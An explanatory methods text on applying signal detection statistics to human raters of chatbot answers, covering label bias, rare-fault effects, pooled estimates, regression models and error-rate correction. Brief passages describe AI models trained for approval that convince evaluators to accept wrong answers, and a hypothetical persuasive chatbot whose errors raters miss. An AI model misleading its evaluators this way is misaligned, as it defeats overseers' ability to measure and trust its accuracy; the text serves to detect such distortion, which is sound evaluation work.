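Raters should not know which system wrote an answer, or whether a person wrote it. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, measured how labels affect raters' choices. They paired human texts with AI versions by GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 and asked online workers which of the two was better. Some workers saw the texts labelled "1" and "2", some saw them correctly labelled "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and some saw those last two labels swapped. Each percentage in the table is based on 1,800 choices.

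| Texts | Human text preferred, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased encyclopedia introductions | 49% | 65% | 32% |
| News summaries | 45% | 61% | 24% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 49% | 64% | 32% |

Swapping the labels on the same texts moved the result by 32 to 37 points. Without labels, workers slightly preferred the AI versions. A study that labelled its texts correctly would have concluded that people write better than these models, when the whole difference would have come from the raters' beliefs about AI.

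The workers who saw no labels also guessed which text a person had written. They were right half the time for the introductions and the persuasive paragraphs, but 57% of the time for the summaries. With 1,800 answers, 57% is reliably above chance and corresponds to a d' of about 0.25, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the sources apart. The AI summaries were longer on average (44 words against 36), which may have helped workers identify them. Removing labels therefore doesn't guarantee that raters are blind to the source, so a careful study also matches the texts on length and formatting.

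The workers made this guess before they stated their preference, so even the unlabelled condition had them thinking about AI authorship. Asking at the end, or asking different people, would be better. If the same people guess at the end, though, someone who dislikes a text may call it AI-written for that reason. Randomly assigning labels, as in this experiment, is the cleanest way to measure the bias.

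### When faults are rare

Chatbot answers may contain few errors, and raters who rarely see an error tend to stop flagging them. The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first demonstration, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. If the targets looked as distinct as before, the searchers' threshold for reporting a target had risen by about 0.95 standard deviations.

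*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but d' did not change reliably. The average increase in c was 1.80 in units of the spread between participants, not in units of c. The true figure may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

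This reluctance is partly rational, since the threshold that maximises accuracy rises when targets are rare. But missing a tumour is far worse than taking a second look at a healthy scan, so that threshold is too high for screening.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that as unethical requests became rare, people began to judge innocuous ones unethical. Judgments of coloured dots and threatening faces shifted in the same way, and warning people or paying them to resist the shift did not prevent it. Safety raters who get no feedback might likewise start flagging milder replies as a chatbot improves,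 which would hide the improvement.

Prevalence may affect judgments of written claims differently. In *Age differences in susceptibility to stroke-related health misinformation on social media*, participants judged whether statements about strokes were true, and making the true ones rare did not reliably shift their criterion. A shift measured on X-rays therefore may not apply in full to chatbot answers. The company can test this by giving some raters a balanced set and others a set with the prevalence they will see at work.

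In content moderation, the rarity of violations also distorts agreement rates. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) scored moderators by precision and recall instead of agreement, because so few videos in ordinary traffic broke the rules. Two moderators who approve everything agree perfectly, even if 1% of the videos break the rules. The study also used a second set of videos that software had marked as suspicious, of which 13–20% were violations. Filtering this way gives raters more violations to find, but they never see the ones the software misses.

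### Remedies for rare faults

Researchers have tried many ways of keeping people alert, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forced delays, splitting the display in two, and showing searchers which areas they hadn't looked at. Adding a second reader had mixed results. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target removed the low-prevalence effect, but it also meant they picked a suspect in every display. When they then had to say whether the suspect was a real target, the effect came back.

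Bursts of frequent targets with feedback have worked better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's team tried, only this one increased detection, and it also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead scattered 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a target. People found more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms did not visibly increase.

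The researchers interpreted this first result as a gain in sensitivity, but the false-alarm rate was too low to rule out a lower threshold. At a rate of 1.1%, lowering the threshold by 0.2 would add only 0.7 percentage points of false alarms, too few for the experiment to detect. Their later eye-tracking experiment is better evidence. The planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes without changing how readily people accepted an item as a target.

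That benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so a company that plants wrong dates may teach its raters to check dates and little else. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the field experiment most relevant to AI developers. On a commercial labelling app, 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback after labelling them. The rest represented the real work, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images was also 20%, individual participants missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous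 cells in the real work and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. Raising that share to 50% reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, as a lower threshold for calling a cell cancerous would.

That change also raised the share of cancerous cells across all images from 20% to 30%, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the feedback or the higher share made the difference. Becker's team found that planted targets helped by changing how common people thought targets were, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

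Epping and colleagues also had some people give a probability instead of a yes or no, and then corrected the probabilities. Their correction is

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β,

where p is the stated probability and f(p) the corrected one. The known-answer images supply α, which stretches or compresses the scale, and β, which shifts it. In signal detection terms, β moves the threshold after the fact. Correcting each person's answers, averaging nine people and then correcting the average cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms near 3%. Majority votes on plain yes/no answers missed 28%. Correcting individuals without correcting the average made misses worse, at about 55%, because the averages came out systematically too low.

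These misses carried over to a neural network trained on the uncorrected yes/no labels. It missed 24% of the cancerous cells, nearly as many as the labels did.

For a study meant to measure d', a balanced set without feedback is usually best, and raters should be told that about half the answers are faulty. Otherwise each rater guesses the prevalence, and differences in c partly reflect those guesses. The c measured in such a study applies only to its conditions. Measuring the threshold raters use at work requires a second study with the prevalence and feedback they get at work. This study should preferably use different raters from the first, because *How one block of trials influences the next* found that people carry a criterion from one block of images into the next.

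### Why pooled answers mislead

Adding up everyone's hits and false alarms to compute a single d' can give the wrong value. Pooling the neutral and reluctant raters lowered their measured d' slightly, but the error can be larger and can go in either direction, as two other pairs show. Ana and Ben each judge 100 faulty and 100 sound answers. Both have a d' of 1.5, but Ana flags readily (c = −1) and Ben is reluctant (c = 1). Cy and Dee can't tell faulty answers from sound ones at all. Cy flags 80% of all answers and happens to get 80 faulty and 20 sound ones, while Dee flags 20% and gets 20 faulty and 80 sound.

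| Raters | Own d' | Pooled hit rate | Pooled false-alarm rate | Pooled d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1.5 each | 68% | 32% | 0.94 |
| Cy and Dee | 0 each | 68% | 32% | 0.94 |

Pooling understates Ana and Ben's skill by more than a third and makes Cy and Dee appear to have skill that neither has. Nobody could tell from the pooled figures which pair was which. Assigning answers to raters at random, with the same mixture for each, prevents the false appearance of skill, but only an analysis that gives each rater a separate criterion prevents the understatement.

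### Signal detection as a regression

Computing d' and c separately for every rater works when each has judged hundreds of answers. With fewer, a probit regression does better. This is a standard statistical model that predicts a yes/no outcome by placing a bell curve behind it. Let x be +½ for a faulty answer and −½ for a sound one. Then

z(probability of a flag) = d' × x − c.

This combines the earlier formulas for z(H) and z(F) in one line, so the regression's slope is d' and its intercept is −c.

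The advantage of writing it this way is that other terms can join the equation. For rater j and answer i,

z(probability of a flag) = (d' + v_j) × x_i − (c + u_j) + w_i.

Here v_j and u_j are how far rater j's sensitivity and criterion lie from the average, and w_i is how much more suspect answer i looks than others of its kind. A multilevel model estimates the spread of each term along with the averages. It pulls the estimate for a rater who judged few answers towards the group average, so a rater who happens to catch all ten faults no longer gets an infinite d'.

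The answer term w_i matters because the company wants to know about future answers, not just the ones in the test. A thousand raters judging the same ten faulty answers give very precise information about those ten. Without w_i, the model would count their verdicts as thousands of independent observations of errors in general.

Including the term also changes the scale of d'. If answers of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of s, the model's d' is √(1 + s²) times the ordinary one. With s at 0.75, a model d' of 1.5 corresponds to an ordinary d' of 1.2. Anyone comparing the model's d' with published values has to convert it first.

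The company can compare two chatbots by adding g × m + h × m × x to the equation, where m is 0 for the old chatbot and 1 for the new one. The change in d' is h, and the change in c is −g. As earlier examples showed, c can change because the curve for faulty answers moved, so the company should also check g − h/2, the change in z(F). If that change is zero, raters treat sound answers as they did before.

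### Fifty items or five hundred

The uncertainty in one rater's d' follows from the uncertainty in the two rates. With n₁ faulty and n₀ sound answers, and φ for the height of the bell curve at a given point, the squared standard error is roughly

H(1 − H) / [n₁ × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀ × φ(z(F))²].

For a neutral rater with a d' of 1.5, H is 0.77, F is 0.23 and φ is 0.30 at both points. If the rater judges fifty answers, half of them faulty, the standard error of d' is 0.39 and the 95% margin is about ±0.8.

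| Answers judged | Neutral rater (c = 0) | Reluctant rater (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, half faulty | ±0.77 | ±1.02 |
| 500, half faulty | ±0.24 | ±0.32 |
| 500, 5% faulty | ±0.56 | ±0.54 |

With 50 answers, the neutral rater's d' could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 2.3, which covers most of the range from a poor rater to a very good one. Ten times as many answers cut the margin of error to about a third. The last row has a realistic mixture, with only 25 faulty answers out of 500. For the neutral rater, those 500 answers are about as informative as 95 answers split equally between faulty and sound ones.

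Kornbrot gives a formula that needs no tables, for a version of the theory with slightly different curves. It measures discrimination by the difference between the log odds of a hit and of a false alarm, and the standard error is

√(1/hits + 1/misses + 1/false alarms + 1/correct rejections).

For 19 hits, 6 misses, 6 false alarms and 19 correct rejections, the difference in log odds is 2.31 and the margin is ±1.30, or 56% of the estimate. The neutral rater's margin of ±0.77 is 51% of 1.5, so with 50 answers both methods give a margin of more than half the estimate. The smallest of the four counts contributes most to the sum of reciprocals that determines the margin, so a study with three false alarms is imprecise however many hits it has.

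The standard error of c is half that of d', because c is half the sum of the two z values with the sign reversed. A small study can therefore detect a half-point shift in bias more easily than a half-point gain in skill. Comparing two raters, or one rater before and after training, makes the margins of error 40% wider.

More raters help only up to a point. If answers of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 0.75, a test with 25 answers of each kind has a margin of error of about ±0.42 on the model's scale, even with an unlimited number of raters. With 250 of each, the margin is ±0.13. If the number of ratings is fixed, it is usually better to spread them over more answers than to collect more ratings of each.

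### Correcting a reported rate

The company also wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers are wrong, and the share that raters flag is a biased estimate of it. If the true share is π, raters flag

A = π × H + (1 − π) × F.

Solving for π gives the correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (A − F) / (H − F).

Suppose raters flag 20% of the answers, and their hit rate was 0.7 and their false-alarm rate 0.1 on a test with known answers. The estimated true rate of faulty answers is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or about 17%. In a thousand answers, about 167 would be faulty. Raters would catch 117 of these and wrongly flag 83 of the 833 sound ones. The corrected count of 167 is close to the raw count of 200 only because the 50 missed faults offset most of the 83 false alarms.

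When faults are rare, false alarms raise the estimate far more than missed faults lower it. If 1% of answers are faulty, the same raters flag 10.6%, while the faults they miss lower the figure by only 0.3 points. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a moderation system in which a language model labels the content. Its developers tuned the prompt mainly to reduce false alarms for this reason, and they re-test it on refreshed sets of known answers in case the policy, the content or the model has changed.

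The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately H and F are estimated. If the test includes 25 sound answers, an estimated false-alarm rate of 0.1 is consistent with a true rate between zero and a little over 0.2, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0% to 29%. With 250 sound answers, the range is about 11% to 22%. Dividing by H − F magnifies every error, and the correction is useless for raters who barely discriminate, because their H and F are nearly equal.

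The correction also assumes that raters keep the same threshold. Suppose the neutral rater takes a balanced test, with H at 0.77 and F at 0.23, and then becomes more reluctant to flag answers at work because only 5% of them are faulty. If c rises to 1, the rater flags 5.8% of all answers, and the correction estimates that −31% are faulty. Since a negative percentage is impossible, the company can at least see that something has changed.

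A more persuasive model may produce no such warning. Suppose the company replaces its chatbot with one that is wrong 30% of the time but is so persuasive that raters catch only 40% of its errors, while still flagging 10% of its sound answers. They flag 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%, of all answers. Correcting this with the old rates gives an estimated error rate of 15%. The company would conclude that the new model is slightly more accurate than the old one, when it makes nearly twice as many errors.

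Wen's team studied models trained for approval. Before training, evaluators rejected about 53% of wrong answers and 35% of right ones from the reading model with the general reward. After training, about half of the model's answers were wrong, but using the earlier rates to estimate its error rate gives a result below zero. This happens with either of the two estimates of how often evaluators rejected its answers.

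The remedy is to have experts check a fresh random sample from each new model, including answers that raters passed. Suppose the raters flag 190 of 1,000 answers from the persuasive chatbot, and experts check 100 of the flagged answers and 100 of the rest. They find errors in 63 and 22 of them. The estimated error rate is

0.19 × 0.63 + 0.81 × 0.22 = 0.30,

with a margin of about seven points. This calculation needs no old values of H and F, so persuasion can't distort it unless it also works on the experts. Nearly all of the margin comes from the unflagged answers, which companies seldom pay experts to read.

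### When nobody has the right answers

Sometimes a company has many ratings but no expert verdicts. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method for this case in 1979, for doctors whose assessments of the same patient disagreed. Their model treats the correct verdict on each answer as unknown and gives each rater a separate hit rate and false-alarm rate. The calculation starts with a provisional verdict on each answer, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's rates against it. It then uses those rates to revise the probability that each answer is faulty, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

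In the revision step, a flag from rater j multiplies the odds of a fault by H_j / F_j, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − H_j) / (1 − F_j), where H_j is the rater's hit rate and F_j the false-alarm rate. Suppose half the answers are faulty, so the odds start at 1. Two weak raters (H = 0.6, F = 0.4) flag an answer and a strong one (H = 0.9, F = 0.1) passes it. The odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.11, or 0.25. The strong rater's pass outweighs the two flags, and the probability of a fault falls from 50% to 20%.

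This method needs at least three raters per answer. Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which give seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns: two rates for each rater and the prevalence. Two raters give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Even with enough raters, the model fits equally well if the labels "faulty" and "sound" are swapped throughout, so the analyst has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance. Interrogators who met GPT-4.5 with its persona were mostly worse than chance, so the method would have classified the people as machines.

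Like Dawid and Skene's model, latent-class signal detection treats the true label as unknown, but it replaces each rater's table of rates with a d', which measures skill, and a set of cut-offs, which measure bias. On a six-point confidence scale, it needs six numbers per rater instead of ten, so it works better with sparse data. However, it assumes that the evidence follows normal distributions.

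Rater-severity models, such as the Rasch models used for hate speech, place every item on a continuous scale instead of in one of two classes, and subtract each rater's general strictness from their scores. They suit panels in which raters judge different answers, provided the assignments overlap enough to link all the raters. But they assume that all raters would rank the items in the same order, and they estimate the raters' consensus on each item, which may differ from the truth.

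The two methods with hidden classes also assume that raters make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Persuasive errors break this assumption, because the same fluent sentence fools many people. Suppose 20% of answers are faulty, and three in ten of those have faults that no rater notices. If raters catch 80% of the other faulty answers, their true hit rate is 56%. With enough raters, either method will class the unnoticed faults as sound and estimate a hit rate of 80% and a prevalence of 14%, and adding more raters will make these estimates look more certain without correcting them.

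The blood-cell data show that shared errors can limit the gain from averaging even when raters don't persuade one another. At the midpoints of the published ranges, individual labellers had a d' of about 1.5. Averaging nine people with independent errors should triple that, to about 4.4, but the corrected averages reached only about 3.2. A correlation of roughly 0.1 between the labellers' errors would be enough to explain the shortfall.

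Majority voting can miss more faults than individual raters do. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous. Individually, they missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes by groups of seven missed more. For example, if each of seven people independently misses a fault 60% of the time, the majority misses it 71% of the time.

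None of these methods can replace expert checks, but they can make a small number of checks more useful by showing which raters deserve more weight and where raters disagree. Some checks should still cover answers on which all raters agreed, because raters who make the same error will agree with each other.

### What to report

Caruso and colleagues identified about 140 eligible comparisons but could use fewer than half, because the publications didn't report enough data. Readers of a rating study can check it, and combine it with others, if it gives:

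- the definition of the signal, who set the reference answers, and how often they disagreed
- the numbers of raters and of items with and without the signal, where the items came from, and how the researchers assigned them
- what raters knew about the source and the prevalence, and what feedback and pay they received
- the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for each rater, at every confidence level
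- d' and c with their margins, the sign convention for c, and the model that produced them
- how the analysis treated "not sure" answers, rates of 0 and 1, and excluded raters
- for any corrected rate, the values of H and F, and which model's outputs they came from.
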